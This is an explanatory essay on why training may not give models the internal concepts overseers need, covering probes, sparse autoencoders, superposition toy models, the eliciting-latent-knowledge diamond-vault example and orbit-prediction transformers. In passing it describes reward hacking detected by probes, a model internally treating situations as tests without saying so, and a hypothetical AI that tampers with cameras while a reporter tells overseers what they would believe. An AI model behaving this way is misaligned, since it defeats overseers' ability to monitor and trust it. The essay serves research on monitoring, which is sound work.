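# The gap between what training makes a model represent and what overseers need it to represent

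## Two ways to rank the concepts inside a model

Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, encode many properties of their input, such as the language of a passage, whether a bracket is still open, and whether the speaker is angry. They learn to encode these properties during training, without developers programming them in, because doing so helps with the task developers score them on. For most of a language model's training, that task is predicting text.

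Overseers hope to read from a model's internal state whether a statement is false, whether a request is dangerous, or whether the model is treating a situation as a test. They can do this only if training has put the property there in a form they can read. Training isn't guaranteed to do so, because a property that matters a great deal to overseers may hardly help the model predict text.

A *concept* here is any property of the input or situation that a model may encode, such as whether a text is toxic. Its *representation* is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it. An *overseer* is a person or system that monitors a model or controls its behaviour.

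### How training puts a concept into a network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The Earth revolves around the": a good model puts a high probability on "sun". Training compares these probabilities with the text as it really continued. The measure of error, the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came. Averaged over $T$ predictions, it is

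$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gave "sun" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

The network processes the input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called *activations*, into another. A large model has thousands of activations at every layer for every token, so researchers treat each list as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions and speak of directions in that space. A matrix converts the last activations into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities. The context can affect the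 prediction only through those last activations.

Gradient descent sets a model's weights by computing, for each batch of text, which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and then moving all the weights slightly in those directions. Early in training on a mixture of English and French, for example, a model's activations are close to random, but by chance some direction among them has slightly higher values on French passages. If the output weights use that direction to raise the probability of "est" and "les", the loss falls a little, so gradient descent strengthens the connection. A clearer signal for French would now lower the loss further, so later updates strengthen the weights in earlier layers that produce it. After many thousands of steps, the direction reliably indicates French.

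Real networks learn many such signals at once, and the signals compete for the same weights, but the account still correctly identifies what drives learning. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that "the loss justifies the representation", meaning that a feature is there because it improved the loss. They conclude that two features that reduce the loss equally well are equally good as far as training is concerned. An overseer, however, may care very much which of the two the network learned.

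### How overseers read and change activations

The simplest tool for reading a concept from a model's activations is a *probe*. To build one for toxicity, a researcher might run the model on a thousand toxic texts and a thousand harmless ones, record the activations at one layer, and fit a small classifier that separates the two groups. The model's weights do not change. A linear probe, $q(z)=\langle z,v\rangle+b$, multiplies each activation in the list $z$ by a fitted number from $v$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. If such a probe works on new examples, the concept is *linearly readable*. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes probes of this general kind that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

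Researchers often grade a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not depend on how common the concept is, so it can make detectors of rare concepts look more useful than they are. For example, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones has a high AUROC. But if one request in 100,000 is dangerous, the monitor raises about 1,100 false alarms for every dangerous request it catches.

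Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. They learn a dictionary of directions, a few of which can be added together to approximately rebuild any given activation. A person or another model then interprets each direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a method that needs even fewer resources, using single neurons chosen by what activates them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

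A newer family of tools turns activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, cut off at the layer the activation came from, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, and the trained pair recovers 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without writing so. Researchers can't verify this directly, but indirect checks were consistent with it. Such descriptions appeared more often on test transcripts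 than on real traffic, and less often after researchers made the tests more realistic. The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions.

The same work includes an example of *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. When asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break, before it wrote the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

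Overseers increasingly want such tools because the older method of reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely to work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on it. The team does not yet think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

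### Predictive value and oversight value

All of these instruments work on the activations that training produced, and training ranks concepts by their predictive value. The *predictive value* of a concept is the amount by which encoding it lowers the training loss, given everything else the model encodes. If a concept matters on a fraction $f$ of tokens and lowers the loss by $\delta$ nats each time, its predictive value is $f\delta$ nats per token.

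A concept's *oversight value* is how much an overseer gains from being able to read or change it. This value has no natural unit, and it depends on the harm the overseer is trying to prevent and on what other evidence would reveal that harm. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitorability as the degree to which people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is behaving as they intended. Its examples of what monitoring should catch are mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies. Concepts that help overseers catch these have oversight value, whether or not they help the model predict the next word.

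Suppose that the concept "this passage is in the past tense" matters once every 50 tokens and reduces the model's loss by 0.2 nats each time. Its predictive value is $0.2/50 = 0.004$ nats per token. Suppose also that "these instructions would help someone poison a water supply" matters once every 100,000 tokens and reduces the loss by 0.05 nats each time. Its predictive value is $0.05/100{,}000 = 0.0000005$ nats per token, which is 8,000 times smaller. Rarity accounts for a factor of 2,000, and the smaller reduction in loss accounts for the remaining factor of 4. Yet a monitor that screens for dangerous requests may need only the second concept.

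The second value is still above zero, and a network with capacity to spare may well learn the concept anyway. Nor do the rankings always conflict. The language of a text scores high on both, if the overseer wants to know why a model has started replying in Russian. Later stages of training also change the loss and the ranking with it. A model that its developers train to refuse harmful requests has to recognise harmfulness in order to refuse, so a concept that earned little in plain text prediction can become worth a lot. (Fel and colleagues separate the concepts a model relies on, as here, from those it expresses.)

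### What an ideal predictor can afford to forget

Some distinctions have no predictive value, and *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives the condition for this. Let $\pi_t$ be the true probabilities of the next token given the whole context. A summary $T_t$ of the context is *predictive sufficient* if some function $h$ recovers those probabilities from it, so that $\pi_t = h(T_t)$. A summary is therefore sufficient if it keeps every distinction that changes the next-token distribution. No richer summary can achieve a lower loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't require keeping any other distinction. In the extreme case of a language where each token depends only on the one before, the current token is a sufficient summary, and an ideal predictor could discard everything earlier.

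Hong also derives the price of forgetting too much. If a summary merges contexts whose next-token distributions differ, the best available prediction for the merged group is the average of those distributions, and the extra loss is the mean divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions) of the true distributions from that average:

$$\text{extra loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\bar\pi_t)\big].$$

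The predictive value of a distinction is the extra loss a model incurs when it cannot make the distinction, multiplied by how often the relevant contexts arise. For example, suppose two contexts are equally common and the next token is always "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is 0.9 in one context and 0.5 in the other. A model that cannot tell the contexts apart does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7 in both, and it loses on average about 0.10 nats more per prediction than a model that can. If "yes" had the same probability in both contexts, merging them would add no loss, however much they differed in other respects.

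This result has two limits. First, Hong's condition concerns only the next token, while a language model's loss covers every position, and later positions can draw on activations from earlier ones. A distinction that doesn't affect the next token can therefore still lower the loss by helping to predict a word fifty tokens later. A fuller summary, the belief state, keeps what bears on the entire future. Second, a distinction that doesn't help prediction may survive. Hong constructs an activation with one part that determines the next token and another that the output weights ignore, and its predictions are still optimal. The loss favors neither keeping nor removing the second part, so overseers cannot count on such leftovers, though they sometimes benefit from them.

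### Why the rankings diverge

A concept with high oversight value can have low predictive value because it rarely comes up in the training text. Few web pages describe an AI agent altering its own logs. Gradient descent averages over all the text in a batch, so the few tokens that the concept would help predict contribute little to each update.

Even a common concept does little to help a model predict text if it makes little difference to what the text says. Paid product reviews are common, for instance, but a competent one reads much like a sincere one, so a model that could tell them apart would predict the next word hardly any better. Subtle security holes in code are similar, because the line after the flaw usually looks the same as it would have without it.

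The hardest cases involve redundant concepts. When two concepts nearly always agree in the training data, a model that encodes one gains almost no predictive value from also encoding the other. "What is true" and "what people would say" are such a pair, because people wrote most of the text that language models train on, and where a widespread belief is wrong, the text mostly repeats it. A model that encodes what people would say therefore gains little from also encoding what is true, but overseers need to know where the two differ.

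Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explored this problem with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to those. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by the video alone. The search may then settle on actions that swap the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one is stolen, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering, which the owner needs to know about but can't see in the video.

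The obvious remedy is to attach a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the scene into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* instead answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give the same answers on every scene that people understand, so they have identical loss. If the diamond is gone but tampering makes the video look normal, the direct translator answers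 "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Christiano and colleagues concede that direct translation looks like the natural outcome, since the predictor already understands the scene, but they say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. If the people who label the training scenes ever make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. More cameras would help to a degree, but they object that sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat those too, and that a world in which owners must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system is unstable. They look for training methods that hold up in the worst case, so a single plausible counterexample counts against a method, even if it is unlikely to occur. The vault example therefore shows that the loss cannot distinguish between the two reporters, but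 experiments would be needed to find out how often real training would produce the wrong one.

### Absent, unreadable or missed

When an overseer fits a probe for a concept and gets an AUROC near 0.5, any of three conditions could be the cause, so the result is less informative than it seems.

If the concept is absent, the network has merged the contexts that the concept would separate, and no instrument can recover the distinction from the activations. Only changing the training data or the objective will help. But a concept missing from one layer may be present in another.

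Alternatively, the activations may carry the concept in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, two activations might each be equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, with the concept present exactly when their signs agree. Neither activation is informative alone, and any weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but their product always identifies the concept. Fel and colleagues found a version of this in networks trained with a penalty on a concept. After some treatments, a linear probe failed, but a quadratic probe, which can use products of activations, still recovered the information. They also found concepts that had moved to another direction, where the old probe no longer detected them but a newly fitted linear probe did.

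That last case falls under the remaining condition, in which the concept is linearly readable but the tool misses it. The labelled examples may be too few or unlike the cases that matter, or the network may store more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition), so that a reading of one picks up interference from others. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) give a clear example in *Circuits Updates*, which they present as preliminary. It concerns the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out concepts at a model's middle layers using the average effect of small changes in the activations on later computation. Some of the text positions in that average are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey grouped similar activations, computed the effect separately for each group and largely discarded the groups that gave poor readings. The new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably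 than the old one. Both lenses are a single linear map per layer, so in the cases where only the new one succeeded, the information was linearly readable and the old lens had missed it.

When a probe fails to find a concept, a researcher can narrow down the possible reasons by refitting it on better data, trying a nonlinear probe and testing other layers. Any success shows that the concept is present, but repeated failure doesn't prove it is absent, because an untried probe might have found it. A change in the model's behaviour doesn't prove absence either. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had put through "unlearning", a procedure meant to delete hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. The models scored lower on questions about the subject, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it from the weights.

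## Small networks with more features than dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of what a language model encodes, so when a probe fails, researchers can't check the result against one. They can write such a list themselves for a network trained on invented data. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to study what a network does when its data contain more features (the usual word for concepts in work on small networks) than it has dimensions. Sometimes the network drops the surplus features. Often it keeps some of them in *superposition*, along directions that are not at right angles, so that each active feature also produces a faint trace of others, called interference.

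### A network that compresses and rebuilds its input

Each input to the toy model is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a hidden layer $h$ with only $m$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants. The column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature $i$ in the hidden layer. If its length is close to zero, the network has dropped the feature. The product $W_i\cdot W_j$ gives the amount of feature $j$ that leaks into the reconstruction of feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers set for each feature:

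$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

A feature's importance is how heavily training penalizes getting it wrong when it is active. Importance multiplied by how often the feature is active corresponds roughly to the feature's predictive value.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always kept only the five most important features, at right angles to one another. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparser, the ReLU version began to store more than five. The less important features shared dimensions first, and at high sparsity even the most important ones did.

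### When sharing is cheaper than dropping

A network with two features and one hidden dimension shows why sparsity matters. It can keep only $x_1$, keep only $x_2$, or store both in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. In the last case, the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, the network returns 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, it returns 0.3 and 0, and both outputs are wrong by 0.5.

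Opposite storage therefore fails only when both features are active. If each is active with probability $p = 1-S$, this happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs, and the mean squared error on those inputs is $1/6$ for each feature. The expected loss from opposite storage is therefore $p^2(I_1+I_2)/6$. Dropping $x_2$ and always guessing its average gives a loss of $I_2(p/3 - p^2/4)$. With equal importances, opposite storage has the lower loss when $p$ is below about 57 per cent. If $x_2$ is a tenth as important as $x_1$, $p$ must be below 16 per cent. Trained networks can also adjust the lengths of the directions and the constants, so the boundaries between their outcomes will differ a little from these. Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in training, with sharp transitions between them.

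When all features become rarer together, the benefit of storing each one falls in proportion to $p$, but the interference falls in proportion to $p^2$, so the network can store more of them. A feature that is rarer than the others, however, is less likely to be stored. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, and the five directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other directions moved towards it and left it less space. Past a certain point, the other four formed two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Many concepts that overseers care about are also rarer than the features they compete with for space.

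A network can lose information about correlated features in a different way. If it has room for only one of two features $a$ and $b$ that tend to occur together, it stores their sum, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and drops their difference, $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, because the sum accounts for most of the variation. But an overseer may need the difference, for example to distinguish "what is true" from "what people would say".

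A network can represent a rare feature poorly even when it has room for it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a replication in which very sparse features seemed to share dimensions even though the hidden layer had room for all of them. The sharing disappeared when training ran for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500. A rare feature appears in few batches, so the network learns it slowly.

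### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned these observations into a problem of dividing up a budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it occupies. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair, 2/5 for each of five features arranged in a pentagon, and 0 for a dropped feature. The capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions.

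Suppose that a little more capacity would lower the loss more if it went to feature A than if it stayed with feature B. Moving it from B to A then improves the network. At the optimum no such move is left, so every feature that has a fraction of a dimension offers the same marginal reduction in loss, $\mu$:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \mu \quad \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1.$$

A feature gets no capacity if its marginal reduction is below $\mu$ even at zero capacity, and a full dimension if its marginal reduction is above $\mu$ even at a capacity of one. The threshold $\mu$ falls as the hidden layer gets wider.

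Whether features share dimensions depends on how quickly the returns to capacity diminish. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. The result depends on the kurtosis $k$, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from occasional large values. When $k$ is 3 or less, as it is for dense features, returns do not diminish, so the network gives whole dimensions to the most important features and drops the rest. When $k$ is above 3, features whose importance lies between $2\mu/(k-1)$ and $\mu$ get part of a dimension. For example, a feature that is active on 9 per cent of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of 20, so it gets some capacity if its importance is above about a tenth of $\mu$.

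### What it costs to favour an overseer's feature

The same reasoning gives the price of making a network store something it would otherwise drop. Take a network with one hidden dimension and two features: a task feature of importance 1 and an oversight feature of importance 0.1. Both are dense and independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The ReLU can be left out, since it doesn't change which dense features the network keeps. Let the hidden value be $h = x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta$, where $x_1$ is the task feature and $x_2$ the oversight feature. The best possible reconstruction then has a mean squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ in the task feature and $\cos^2\theta$ in the oversight feature, so

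$$L_{\text{task}} = \sin^2\theta + 0.1\cos^2\theta .$$

The minimum is at $\theta = 0$. The network keeps the task feature, drops the oversight feature and has a task loss of 0.1.

Now add an auxiliary objective, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared error in the oversight feature:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \sin^2\theta + (0.1+\lambda)\cos^2\theta .$$

Since $\sin^2\theta$ and $\cos^2\theta$ add up to 1, the total is a weighted average of 1 and $0.1+\lambda$, and the minimum puts all the weight on the smaller number. With $\lambda = 0.5$, keeping the task feature gives a total of 0.6 and keeping the oversight feature gives 1, so the network still keeps the task feature. The penalty has no effect until $\lambda$ passes 0.9, and then the network switches completely, so no value of $\lambda$ gives a partial improvement in oversight for a smaller rise in task loss. After the switch, the network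 stores the oversight feature perfectly and loses the task feature, which raises its task loss from 0.1 to 1.0.

With a second hidden dimension, the network can represent both features with zero error, so the penalty does not reduce task performance for any $\lambda$, though the developer has to pay for the wider layer. If the oversight feature had no importance for the task, spare room alone would not push the network to store it, but even the smallest penalty would. The loss of capability therefore depends less on the concept itself than on how scarce capacity is when the developer adds the penalty.

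Sparsity also eases the shortage of dimensions. Suppose that each feature is active on 30 per cent of inputs, with values between 0 and 1 as in the original toy model. The network can now store the two features in opposite directions, and by the formulas above this is worthwhile once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.14. The task loss then roughly doubles, from about 0.008 to 0.017, whereas the dense network's loss rose tenfold.

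A developer might instead try to remove superposition to make the remaining features easier to find. Elhage and colleagues note that penalizing the total activation of the hidden layer does this in their toy models but raises the loss. The penalty eliminates features below some threshold of importance, which could include the ones an overseer is looking for. They expected removing superposition to raise the loss much more in language models, where many features are very sparse, although reducing it slightly should have little effect because the loss barely changes near its minimum. Training transformers with most weights set to zero is a later attempt at a similar trade-off.

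Experiments on image classifiers are consistent with this account of scarcity. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, small changes to the input designed to cause errors, as superposition formed. They suggested that networks trained to resist attacks would have to give up superposition and store fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and found that it holds only in some conditions. Training against attacks as much as doubled the number of features on two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60 per cent on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them, so the extra demand of resisting attacks displaced features mainly where capacity was scarce.

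To count features without knowing them in advance, Bereska and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and calculated each learned direction's share $a_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of features is $F = \exp(-\sum_i a_i\log a_i)$, and dividing it by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. If two neurons represent four equally active features, $F = 4$ and the ratio is 2. On toy models, where the true value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. The results also supported the role of sparsity. When the researchers compressed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, performance collapsed before the ratio rose above 1, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input. But the measure weights each feature by its activity, so a rare dangerous concept could appear or vanish and hardly change the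 total.

### Equal importance, unequal share of the activations

So far, networks have represented some features less well than others because those features were less valuable or less frequent. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. But these features were equally common and equally important to the output, as well as independent of each other. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new examples.

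The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, reports over 50 per cent for the easy feature and around 5 per cent for the hard one.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features earlier. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one afterwards, the gap narrowed somewhat, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate signals. To account for these signals, the researchers also counted the variance due to all 16 possible patterns of the four inputs behind the hard feature. Counting this variance still left a large gap on its own, but removed the gap entirely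 when the network had also learned the hard feature first.

Frequency also affected how much variance a feature took up. Features present in 10 per cent of examples took up less than equally difficult ones present in half, although the networks again learned both perfectly. The bias toward easy features isn't universal. In some image networks, shape took up more variance than colour, even though colour is easier to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured hard features.

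Whether an overseer finds the hard feature depends on the method. A linear probe trained on labelled examples could still find it, since the network's own output layer reads it with a linear map. Methods that search without labels for the largest patterns in the activations are more likely to miss it, even though the network computes it without error. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better on the hard feature. The researchers argue that sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because their training favors reconstructing whatever varies most.

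### From toy networks to language models

Most of these experiments use independent features, but concepts in real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design to store which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. They found that interference can help as well as harm. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the network gives them overlapping directions, and the presence of one helps it reconstruct the other. The network recovered more than half of the variation in the word "Beatles" in real passages, but almost none when the word appeared by itself.

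A concept that a model stores this way might be easy to read in typical cases but hard to read when the concepts that usually appear with it are absent. That would be a problem for a monitor, which is meant to catch cases like a dangerous request in an unusual setting.

In the same experiment, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a set standard from a network with 800 hidden dimensions, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. A linear probe might still detect some of those words. The standard measures how closely a decoder reproduces the values, whereas AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks passages with the word above passages without it. The nonlinearity in these networks is a ReLU, which never reverses the order of two values, so a probe without it might still rank the passages correctly.

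Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied whether language models drop rare features or store them with overlap. They first trained a version of the toy model in which some features are far more common than others, and could produce either behaviour by changing how strongly training shrinks the weights. In one regime, the network stored the common features cleanly and ignored the rest. In the other, it stored nearly everything, with the directions for common features nearly at right angles and those for rare features overlapping more. They then examined the output matrices of four families of open language models, with up to about 70 billion parameters. These resembled the second regime. The matrices represented rare tokens as well as common ones, and the average squared overlap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

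This is some reason to expect language models to represent rare concepts rather than drop them. But Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features, and tokens are a favourable case because a language model has to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, so it needs some direction for each. The architecture doesn't reserve a direction for a concept such as "this request is dangerous".

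Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They thought superposition itself was likely to carry over, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns. The toy networks also only have to reproduce their inputs, while a language model has to compute new features from the text across many layers. The arithmetic in the $\lambda$ example depends on knowing the two importances and the number of dimensions. For a language model, nobody knows how much representing a concept such as deception lowers the loss, how many other concepts compete with it, or what $\mu$ is at a given layer. The toy models suggest that an oversight penalty should hurt performance less as capacity grows, but to measure how much it hurts, developers have to train models with and without the penalty and compare them.

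## A model that predicts orbits without representing force

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that learns to predict planetary orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. The orbits are simulated, so researchers know exactly which quantities produced them, as they do with the invented data of the toy networks.

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets circling a star. The planets' positions, recorded at regular intervals, formed one sequence per system. Each coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens, depending on which narrow bin it fell into, and the sequences totaled 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next token, as a language model does.

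The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position on new solar systems (an $R^2$ above 0.9999). Their mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower than that of repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times lower when predicting 100 steps ahead.

Newton's mechanics explains such orbits using the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up the *state*. The state determines the force on a planet, which determines how its path bends. But Kepler had already predicted orbits almost perfectly without using any notion of force, from the geometric rule that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Accurate predictions therefore don't show which quantities a model encodes.

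### The inductive bias probe

An ordinary probe shows whether someone can read a quantity from a model's activations. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know which quantities a model relies on when it learns something new, so they designed an inductive bias probe. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* gives Vafa's comparison with a much simpler world, in which a frog moves along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". The probe starts with a model trained to predict these calls. The researchers give each pad a random value of 0 or 1, take 100 sequences of calls, and label each with the value of the pad where the frog ends up. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these labels and record its predictions for other sequences. They do this 100 times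 in all, each time starting from the original model with new random values. If the model generalizes by pad, two sequences that end on the same pad will get the same prediction every time, while sequences that end on different pads will often get different ones.

For orbits the state is continuous, so the labels are random linear functions of the state instead of random values. The researchers measure how far apart the predictions for two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ are, averaged over the fine-tuned copies $\hat m_D$:

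$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big].$$

They computed the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state as input. If the model generalized by state, its values should match the oracle's, but they did not. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

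### A different law for every sample

Vafa and colleagues then tested force directly. They fine-tuned the model on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law, $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. Symbolic regression did recover Newton's law on all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that looked up the two training examples with the most similar true states, so the labels contained enough information for a learner that had the right state.

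However, the orbits contained almost no information about one part of the target, the planet's own mass. Gravity pulls on a planet in proportion to its mass, so heavier and lighter planets accelerate the same way, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. This missing information doesn't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the formula was again wrong.

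A poor result after fine-tuning does not prove that the original model lacked the information, because fine-tuning changes the weights. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) warns that adapting a model can corrupt the physics it encodes. The main reply to the orbit study used linear probes, which do not change the weights.

### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the released orbit model and found that it lacked even a good map of space. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Gravity depends on distance, which would be hard to compute from such a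 poor map. A lack of capacity does not seem to have caused the poor map. In a simpler test with sine waves, the map stopped improving once the vectors had about eight dimensions, but using fewer bins improved it greatly.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so the models would become robust to their own small errors. When a model could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

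Newtonian mechanics explains why two positions favour force. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2 .$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend due to the acceleration $a_t$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that is given only two positions can get the straight line directly from them but has to compute the bend.

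This change made the model less accurate than models with longer contexts. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. Training therefore didn't favor the Newtonian solution until the researchers made the alternative harder. The recipe is also limited, because all the orbits in their main dataset circle a star of the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data that mass varied, and two positions aren't enough to determine it. A high probe score also doesn't show that the model would apply Newton's law when it learns a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests.

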